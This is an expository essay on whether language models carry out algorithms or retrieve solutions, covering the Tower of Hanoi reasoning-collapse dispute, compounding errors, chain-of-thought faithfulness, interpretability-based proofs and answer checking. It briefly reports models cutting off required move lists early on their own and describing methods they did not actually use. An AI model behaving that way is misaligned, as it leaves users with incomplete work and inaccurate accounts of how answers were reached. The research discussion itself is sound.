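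Success at the Tower of Hanoi would have been weaker evidence of a learned algorithm than it seems. The puzzle always starts from the same position, so there is only one problem for each number of disks. The shortest solutions for one to ten disks total only 2,036 moves, which a model could have memorized. Starting from a random legal position would be a better test, because there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them for ten disks.

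### Output limits and an unsolvable puzzle

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. Each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and fit within the 64,000 allowed, but thirteen need about 82,000 and do not. Some models also stopped early on purpose. In one repetition of the test, a model wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

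Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, it is impossible to get everyone across under the rules, yet the original study counted attempts at these puzzles as failures.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks, but their main findings did not depend on either. Models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 trips, and often made an illegal move by the fourth trip. In Hanoi with ten disks, their first mistake typically came around move 100, long before they could run out of tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that the models stopped early on their own, but stopping early can't explain an illegal move at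 move 100.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for fifteen disks, instead of listing the moves. Their accuracy was very high and they used under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models can therefore produce the algorithm, but this doesn't rule out lookup, because textbooks and websites contain many copies of the program and it is the same for any number of disks. Listing all 32,767 moves tests a different ability, which is carrying out the algorithm.

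The trial with the algorithm in the prompt is also hard to interpret. If the models already knew the Hanoi algorithm, as Lawsen's result suggests, supplying it again would not help. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection with Checker Jumping, a less well-known puzzle. However, the algorithm they supplied for it was a search that tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so the models still had to carry out the search to find the right moves.

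*LEAD* (2026) describes a more informative version of this trial. The prompt contains the best strategy for both puzzles, and the model writes down the position after every move. Researchers can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

### One mistake in a thousand moves

A model can also fail a long puzzle because small errors add up, as they do in a long sum. If errors are independent, the probability of getting every move right in the Tower of Hanoi is:

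| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 0% | About 0% | 4% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would thus usually succeed with eight disks and almost always fail with twelve, even though it uses the same method for both. The drop looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

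This explanation fits some of Apple's results but not all of them. With an error rate of 1%, the first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average, as it did with ten disks. But at that rate Claude would have solved 73% of the five-disk puzzles, and it solved nearly all of them. Claude also failed within 50 moves with twelve disks, though it got through more than 100 with ten. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are the same as the ten-disk solution, so a model following the standard procedure should get equally far in both on average. The error rate therefore seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle.

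Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from randomness in choosing the next token. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks when they turned this randomness off. With it on, the model solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model can also make mistakes that don't involve chance.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to find it themselves. They gave models a list of words, each with a number from −99 to 99, and then named one word at a time. The models had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they answered without writing any reasoning, even the best one dropped below 50% accuracy within 15 steps.

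The errors also became more frequent as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more often the model made a new one at step 100. Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers then gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

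| Model | Words added up |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, GPT-5 would solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi about 90% of the time, though moving disks may be harder than adding numbers.

All these calculations assume that a model never recovers from a mistake. Dziri and colleagues allowed for recovery in their mathematical argument. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a model that has gone wrong returns to the right path with probability c. After many steps, the probability that it is on the right path approaches

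c / (c + ε)

Dziri and colleagues assumed that models recover only by luck, so that c is much smaller than ε and the result is close to zero. But if a model checks its work, c may be much larger. With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.009, it would be on the right path 90% of the time, however long the task. A model can catch and correct errors in its chain of thought, but not in the final list of moves, where a single illegal move fails the attempt.

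*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that corrects a language model's errors from outside the model. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. At each step, a program gives the model the current position repeatedly until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. If each vote is right 99.9% of the time and the required lead is three, a wrong answer wins only about once in a billion steps, so the whole solution is right about 99.9% of the time. The system as a whole carries out an algorithm, but the program keeps track of the position, and the model only has to make one move at a time.

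### Newer models on the same kinds of puzzle

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine types of puzzle. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi. At level 4, accuracy collapsed for every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did much better than the other four on River Crossing, which the 2025 models had failed even when the solution needed only 11 trips.

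No model was best on every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6 but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Rubik's Cube at level 6. Utsho and colleagues see this as a sign that the models use heuristics specific to one kind of puzzle. They also argue that as puzzles get harder, a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one relying on heuristics should fail suddenly.

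The argument about sudden collapse is weak for the Tower of Hanoi because a fixed error rate per move also produces a steep drop, as the table above shows. Utsho and colleagues make the same calculation. They also count an attempt as a collapse if the model doesn't produce a complete answer within its token budget, so some collapses may be due to length, as in the dispute over Apple's study. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) points out the related problem that a larger puzzle has both a longer solution and more pieces to track. Its tests spell out every step of a procedure and vary the number of steps separately from how far back the model has to look.

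Simpler tasks give clearer evidence that errors still add up. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can follow chains of equivalences, such as inferring a = c from a = b and b = c. DeepSeek-V3.2, the study's standard model, failed as soon as a problem needed more than one step. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate below 1%, but the rate rose as the chains got longer.

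In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls Apple's results "wrong" and blames a quirk in how companies trained an earlier generation of models. He says models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article gives no puzzle scores for GPT-5.5, and the OpenAI model that Utsho and colleagues tested, GPT-5 Pro, is older. The improvement on River Crossing makes Bubeck's claim plausible, but testing it would require running the newer models on the same puzzles.

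### Does the written reasoning show the procedure?

Researchers can't assume that a chain of thought records how a model reached its answer, so they may still have to infer the procedure from errors. A model can describe a method it did not use, as Claude did when it said it had carried a 1 to add 36 and 59. Claude gave that explanation after its answer, however, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it.

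Quanta Magazine describes three experiments that tested how much the text matters:

- In 2025, the laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones. The model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another model, trained only on correct traces, sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution.
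- In 2024, researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.
- In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30–60% of the steps written by some leading open models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

These results show that a readable chain of thought may not be the procedure that produced the answer, but they don't show that the text never matters. A step that checks an earlier result has no effect when that result was right, just as removing one heuristic often changes nothing when others support the same answer. Dots give a network more positions in which to calculate, but unlike written numbers, they can't record a running total for later steps.

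On tasks that require many steps in order, a model's written reasoning seems to help it reach the answer. Sinha and colleagues found that even the largest standard models could not add more than six numbers at once if they had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, could add more than 100. To find out whether a model uses the running total it has written, researchers could change that total and see whether the final answer changes by the same amount. Removing whole steps or replacing the entire chain of thought does not test this.

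Companies typically train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior led to a reward. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this training gives models any incentive to write chains of thought that match how they reach their answers.

### "Approximate retrieval" and human-like reasoning

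Kambhampati calls what reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model's training text contains a huge number of worked solutions, and the model combines pieces of them into a plausible new one. The chain of thought adds text that makes a good solution more likely to come next. He compares it to a person mumbling to jog their memory, where the choice of words hardly matters.

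This would explain why irrelevant traces can work, and why models have improved most in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers. Training can then reward whatever text led to a correct result, without requiring the model to learn a general procedure. Kambhampati thinks the models have probably not learned the algorithm in most cases, and that Apple's puzzles exposed the limit of how many steps they can imitate. He presents this as a working hypothesis and does not deny that the models produce important results.

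Bubeck describes OpenAI's models differently: "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would." He had been asked whether a recent proof depended on outside tools, such as the proof-checking language Lean. He said that people don't use Lean when they reason, and that anyone can read the chain of thought OpenAI released. According to Quanta Magazine, however, the released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another AI model. Outsiders therefore can't check the original text to see whether the model reasoned as a person would.

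Approximate retrieval is close to the retrieval by similarity described for smaller networks, but it is harder to test. The exemplar model of noun endings predicted a particular ending for each invented adjective, whereas Kambhampati's hypothesis doesn't specify how similar a new problem has to be to old ones, or how freely a model can combine their solutions. If a model can combine them in any way that works, the hypothesis doesn't differ much from Bubeck's view, because mathematicians also build new arguments from methods they have learned.

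The two views differ most clearly on unfamiliar problems. If models depend on worked examples, they should do worse on problems with few similar examples, even when those problems are no harder. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this as one reason Claude could make 100 correct Hanoi moves but failed at River Crossing within a few trips. River Crossing puzzles with more than a few pairs are probably rare on the web. But the two puzzles also make different demands. Lawsen points out that choosing the next Hanoi move is trivial for anyone who knows the algorithm, and Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that River Crossing offers more possible moves at each step. A fair test would compare puzzles that make the same demands but differ in how often they appear in the training text.

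### The unit distance problem

An open problem has no known answer for a model to memorize. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models solved the unit distance problem, a famous geometry question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to determine how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface, and how fast that number grows as n increases.

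For example, 100 points in a 10 × 10 grid, with neighbours one unit apart, have 180 pairs at distance one. The same grid has 268 pairs that are five units apart, because a point 3 units across and 4 units up from another is also at distance 5. Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes one unit therefore gives a better arrangement of the 100 points. Checking individual arrangements can't establish how the maximum number of unit-distance pairs grows with n, so a solution needs a proof.

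Nobody had found this proof before, so the model can't have looked it up. A proof is also much harder to guess than a number. A model can write faulty steps and still get a multiplication right, as GPT-3 did, but in a proof the steps are the answer, and each one has to follow from the ones before it. The result is therefore correct for the reasons stated in the proof, even if the model's chain of thought was misleading or partly irrelevant.

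Lookup is easier to rule out here than in some other recent work. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 mathematical problems. The AI may have seen the rediscovered solutions in its training text, but the improved ones go beyond that text.

A new proof does not show how the model found its steps. The model may have adapted arguments from similar problems, which would be retrieval by similarity for parts of a proof. It may also have used heuristics about which methods tend to work, or searched systematically and discarded what failed. Human mathematicians do all of these things. Tracing the steps to training documents, as Ruis and colleagues did for simple arithmetic, would help distinguish these possibilities, but requires access to the model's weights and training data.

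Success on an open problem also says little about how reliable a model is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. In 1,000 attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If someone can recognize a correct proof, the model needs to produce it only once, even if the other 999 attempts fail. OpenAI's model may not have succeeded this way, since Quanta Magazine says it solved the unit distance problem "in one shot". But the calculation shows why a model can produce a major proof and still fail at a long puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which requires 1,023 correct moves in a row.

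Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, mainly wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. To measure reliability in mathematics, researchers would need to know how many open problems a model attempted and how often it failed, as well as which ones it solved.

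## What the evidence says about untested inputs

Counting failures is the simplest way to measure how reliable a model is. Suppose a model answers 3,000 randomly and independently chosen questions without a mistake. If it fails on a share p of all such questions, the probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A model that fails on 0.1% of questions has about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 random questions without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 such questions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of questions, so it takes about three million questions without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million.

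This limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. When two random ten-digit numbers are added, the chance that a carry travels from the units column through all the others is only about one in two billion. A model that gets every such sum wrong would almost certainly pass a test of 3,000 random sums, but anyone who tried 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445 would find the fault.

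The questions also have to be independent. If the 3,000 questions come from 100 templates with 30 sets of names each, and the model treats all versions of a template alike, the test contains only 100 independent trials and the limit rises to about 3%.

### Same score, different rule

Two models with equal scores can behave differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of one model. Their scores were similar on the standard test but varied widely on a test of syntax. That year, D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test are compatible with several solutions. A good score therefore doesn't show which solution a model has learned.

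Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied the same problem in 270 small transformers. The networks had to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Every true string in training was properly nested, and every false one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two numbers. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of each bracket in an order that breaks the nesting:

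| String | Kind found in | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Starts with an opening bracket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
|)) | Training | No | No | Yes |
|)( | New test | Yes | No | Yes |
| ))(( | New test | Yes | No | No |

One group of networks rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires, and another accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires. A small third group judged the new strings by the first bracket alone. That heuristic gets only 75% of ordinary strings right, so these networks must have used a better method on ordinary strings and the heuristic on new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

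One-layer networks never learned nesting, while networks with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting, depending on the training settings and the random seed. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks but counting in three-layer ones, so it is hard to say in advance which rule is simpler for a network to learn.

The networks that count brackets have learned an algorithm, in the sense that counting correctly determines whether any string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. But that algorithm is wrong for checking nesting. Finding a sound algorithm inside a network is therefore good evidence about how the network will handle new inputs only if the algorithm solves the intended task.

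### Predicting errors from inside the network

Knowing a network's mechanism can show where errors are likely before anyone tests those inputs. Qwen estimates carries, so it should make mistakes when the estimate is close to a whole number, and the Pizza method should have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

Li and colleagues could partly predict which rule a network would follow by looking only at how it processed ordinary strings. In some networks, an attention head distinguished the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule. Networks with such a head were more likely to reject the badly ordered strings.

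However, these heads didn't always help the network do so. When the researchers made all the heads attend equally to every earlier position, networks with one type of head got worse at rejecting badly ordered strings, but networks with another type got better. The same change lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so an ablation on familiar inputs can miss a part that matters on unfamiliar ones. The researchers also based the prediction on a comparison of many networks whose behaviour on the new strings they could measure, whereas a developer usually wants to know about just one network.

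Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted errors within a single language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. The model has to compare the price with each limit, and researchers can locate where it stores the results. For each new question, the team copied these results into the model's processing of questions it had already answered correctly. If the answers changed as they should, the researchers predicted that the model had answered the new question correctly.

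They scored this check by how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. When they changed the currency format, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The model's confidence scored 0.63 at identifying the errors, while the internal check scored 0.86. The check was the best method in eight of ten such tests. Its lead was smaller on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Researchers know only part of the mechanism the model uses to answer these questions. With distracting text added to them, the check scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for confidence.

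This method can flag a doubtful answer, but it has to run the model on the question first. It doesn't give a list of the questions that will fail.

### From a circuit to a proof

For very small networks, researchers can use a known circuit to prove a minimum accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but this quickly becomes impractical for longer lists.

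The researchers therefore looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, then copies what it attends to. For the list 17, 5, 40, 23, nearly all the weight goes to 40. A list such as 39, 39, 40, 39 is riskier because the three 39s together get almost as much weight as the 40.

The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. A mix of smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would if it filled all their places. If the network is right on 17, 17, 40, 23, on 5, 5, 40, 23 and on a few similar lists, it must also be right on 17, 5, 40, 23. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers.

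Some proofs are even shorter because they use the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. The network's weights don't follow this pattern exactly, so a proof must allow for the unexplained part taking whatever value would do the most harm. An ordinary ablation might instead replace that part with its average.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
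|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on combined effects | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row. With a guarantee of 70.2%, the proof can't rule out wrong answers on the other 29.8% of lists, but the networks may still get those right. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to judge explanations that researchers found by other methods.

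Guarantees are much harder to prove for larger networks because worst-case assumptions build up. Suppose two unexplained parts each shift a score by 5 points, always in opposite directions. Their effects cancel, but a proof that limits each part separately has to allow for a shift of 10. If each of ten layers could double an error, the proof would have to allow it to grow about a thousandfold. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. When they approximated several sets of weights separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases.

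Random testing would give a tighter estimate of these networks' average accuracy than the proof does. A network that is right 99.92% of the time would probably make two or three mistakes on 3,000 random lists, which would put its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, which allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%. But the proof has no sampling error, and the researchers can adapt the method to lists drawn in other ways.

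### More than one circuit fits

A proof is valid regardless of the explanation that inspired it, but most studies of circuits don't include one. They usually test a circuit on the same kind of data used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that an explanation can look faithful on those data and fail on other data. It also reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially.

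Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a network's behaviour has only one valid explanation. They used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every possible circuit. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

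The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for the intermediate results of each inside the network. Both algorithms passed a causal test perfectly, meaning that changing the supposed intermediate results changed the network's answers exactly as the algorithm predicted. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits.

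XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from random noise the researchers added, and the competing explanations give the same output for all four, so this ambiguity does not affect predictions about XOR. The choice of explanation matters when explanations match on every tested input but differ on others, as plus and quus do. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if they are useful for predicting or controlling the network.

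Different circuits may also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They used common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but a circuit found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups' circuits reproduced at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

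To check their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and give a memorized answer after another. The method correctly found different circuits with different functions. So even if it can't identify a unique circuit, it can distinguish copying from lookup, at least in a network trained to do both.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits can greatly exaggerate their accuracy. Researchers often select connections but then test the circuit with all the outgoing connections of the selected parts. Testing this way raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so faithfulness scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

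*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found less reassuring results when it varied the choices a researcher makes in finding a circuit, such as how to switch off parts and how large the circuit may be. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but agreement between what they did was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Both studies could be right, since circuits may agree across groups of words when the method stays fixed and still depend heavily on the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which also finds unstable circuits, suggests giving more weight to important connections to see whether a stable core remains.

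### Adding the mechanism to the grade

Habibi and colleagues propose that future benchmarks certify a model's mechanism as well as report its accuracy. In their test on database queries, a model passes an example if it meets three conditions. Changing the column name supplied with the request must change which answer the model prefers. Restoring the original name's activity in a single layer must undo at least 90% of that change. The layer that works best across all the examples must also reach that 90% threshold on this example.

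The model trained with column names passed the mechanism test on 17 percentage points more of the examples than the model trained without them. Habibi and colleagues compare this with a gap of about 6 points in the share of names the models got right. But on a stricter ordinary measure, the share of queries that were entirely correct, the models scored 94.0% and 72.1%, a larger gap than on the mechanism test.

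The researchers also withheld the column names from the model trained with them, and its share of entirely correct queries fell from 94.0% to 0.0%. The model depended on the names, although the unfamiliar format may have caused part of the drop. In this case, the internal test added little to what behaviour alone could show.

The proposal also requires someone to decide which mechanisms are acceptable. A model that used the column names correctly but spread the work over several layers could fail the second condition. A test for modular addition that accepted only the Clock would fail a perfectly accurate network that used the Pizza. Habibi and colleagues limit their proposal to tasks with a clear intended algorithm, and say the thresholds need calibrating on models whose mechanisms are known.

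### Checking the answer instead

If people can check every answer, they don't need to know how the model found it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Checking is less useful for a long sum, because it takes about as much work as adding the numbers again.

The proof-checking language Lean makes this kind of check possible in mathematics by testing every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. A proof that Lean accepts is correct whether the model found it by a general method, by adapting a remembered argument or by luck. Mathematicians can therefore rely on computer-checked proofs from 2026 without knowing how the AI systems found them. They still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of a different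 statement.

Checking a model's answers filters out wrong ones but doesn't make the model more likely to find right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. Without a checker, the user can't tell which 40 answers are wrong. A perfect checker rejects those 40, but the model has still solved only 60 problems. With or without a checker, getting 60 out of 100 doesn't show how many problems the model would solve in a harder set.

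Many AI systems already work with programs that check their output. Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best reasoning models succeed partly because ordinary software often guides them and verifies their output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, uses the proof checker Lean.

Running a program only partly verifies it, because a program that passes every test may fail on another input. But a program is usually much easier to understand than a network's weights. Anyone who can read the short Tower of Hanoi programs that models wrote for Lawsen can verify that they work for any number of disks, but nobody can verify this by reading the weights of a model that lists the moves itself.

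### When there is no checker

In many areas, people can't easily check an answer when they need it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things", including in fields where they can't verify the results.

In a later interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Mitchell illustrates the danger with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. When asked for 14 plus 12, Hans tapped a hoof 26 times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed if it couldn't see the questioner or the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been responding to unconscious signals in people's faces.

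Mitchell describes a similar result with an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. The system could still answer them when researchers left out the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions was associated with the right answers. Mitchell uses both cases to argue for control experiments, and also warns of performance without competence, as when a student has memorized a textbook solution but can't solve a slightly different problem.

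Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than discounting their results because of how the models got them. "We're trying to be useful," he told Quanta Magazine. Mitchell accepts that this can be reasonable. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, relies on statistical associations that nobody understands, but it seems to work.

A good record, such as 3,000 correct answers, is a strong argument for using a system on similar inputs. It is a weaker argument when the inputs change and nobody can check the results. The horse Clever Hans answered reliably when the questioner knew the answer but failed when the questioner didn't, which is when a correct answer would have been most useful.

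Mitchell hopes that studying the inner workings of AI systems will eventually show what kinds of mistakes they are likely to make and perhaps how to fix them, but doesn't think anyone has yet worked out exactly how to do this.
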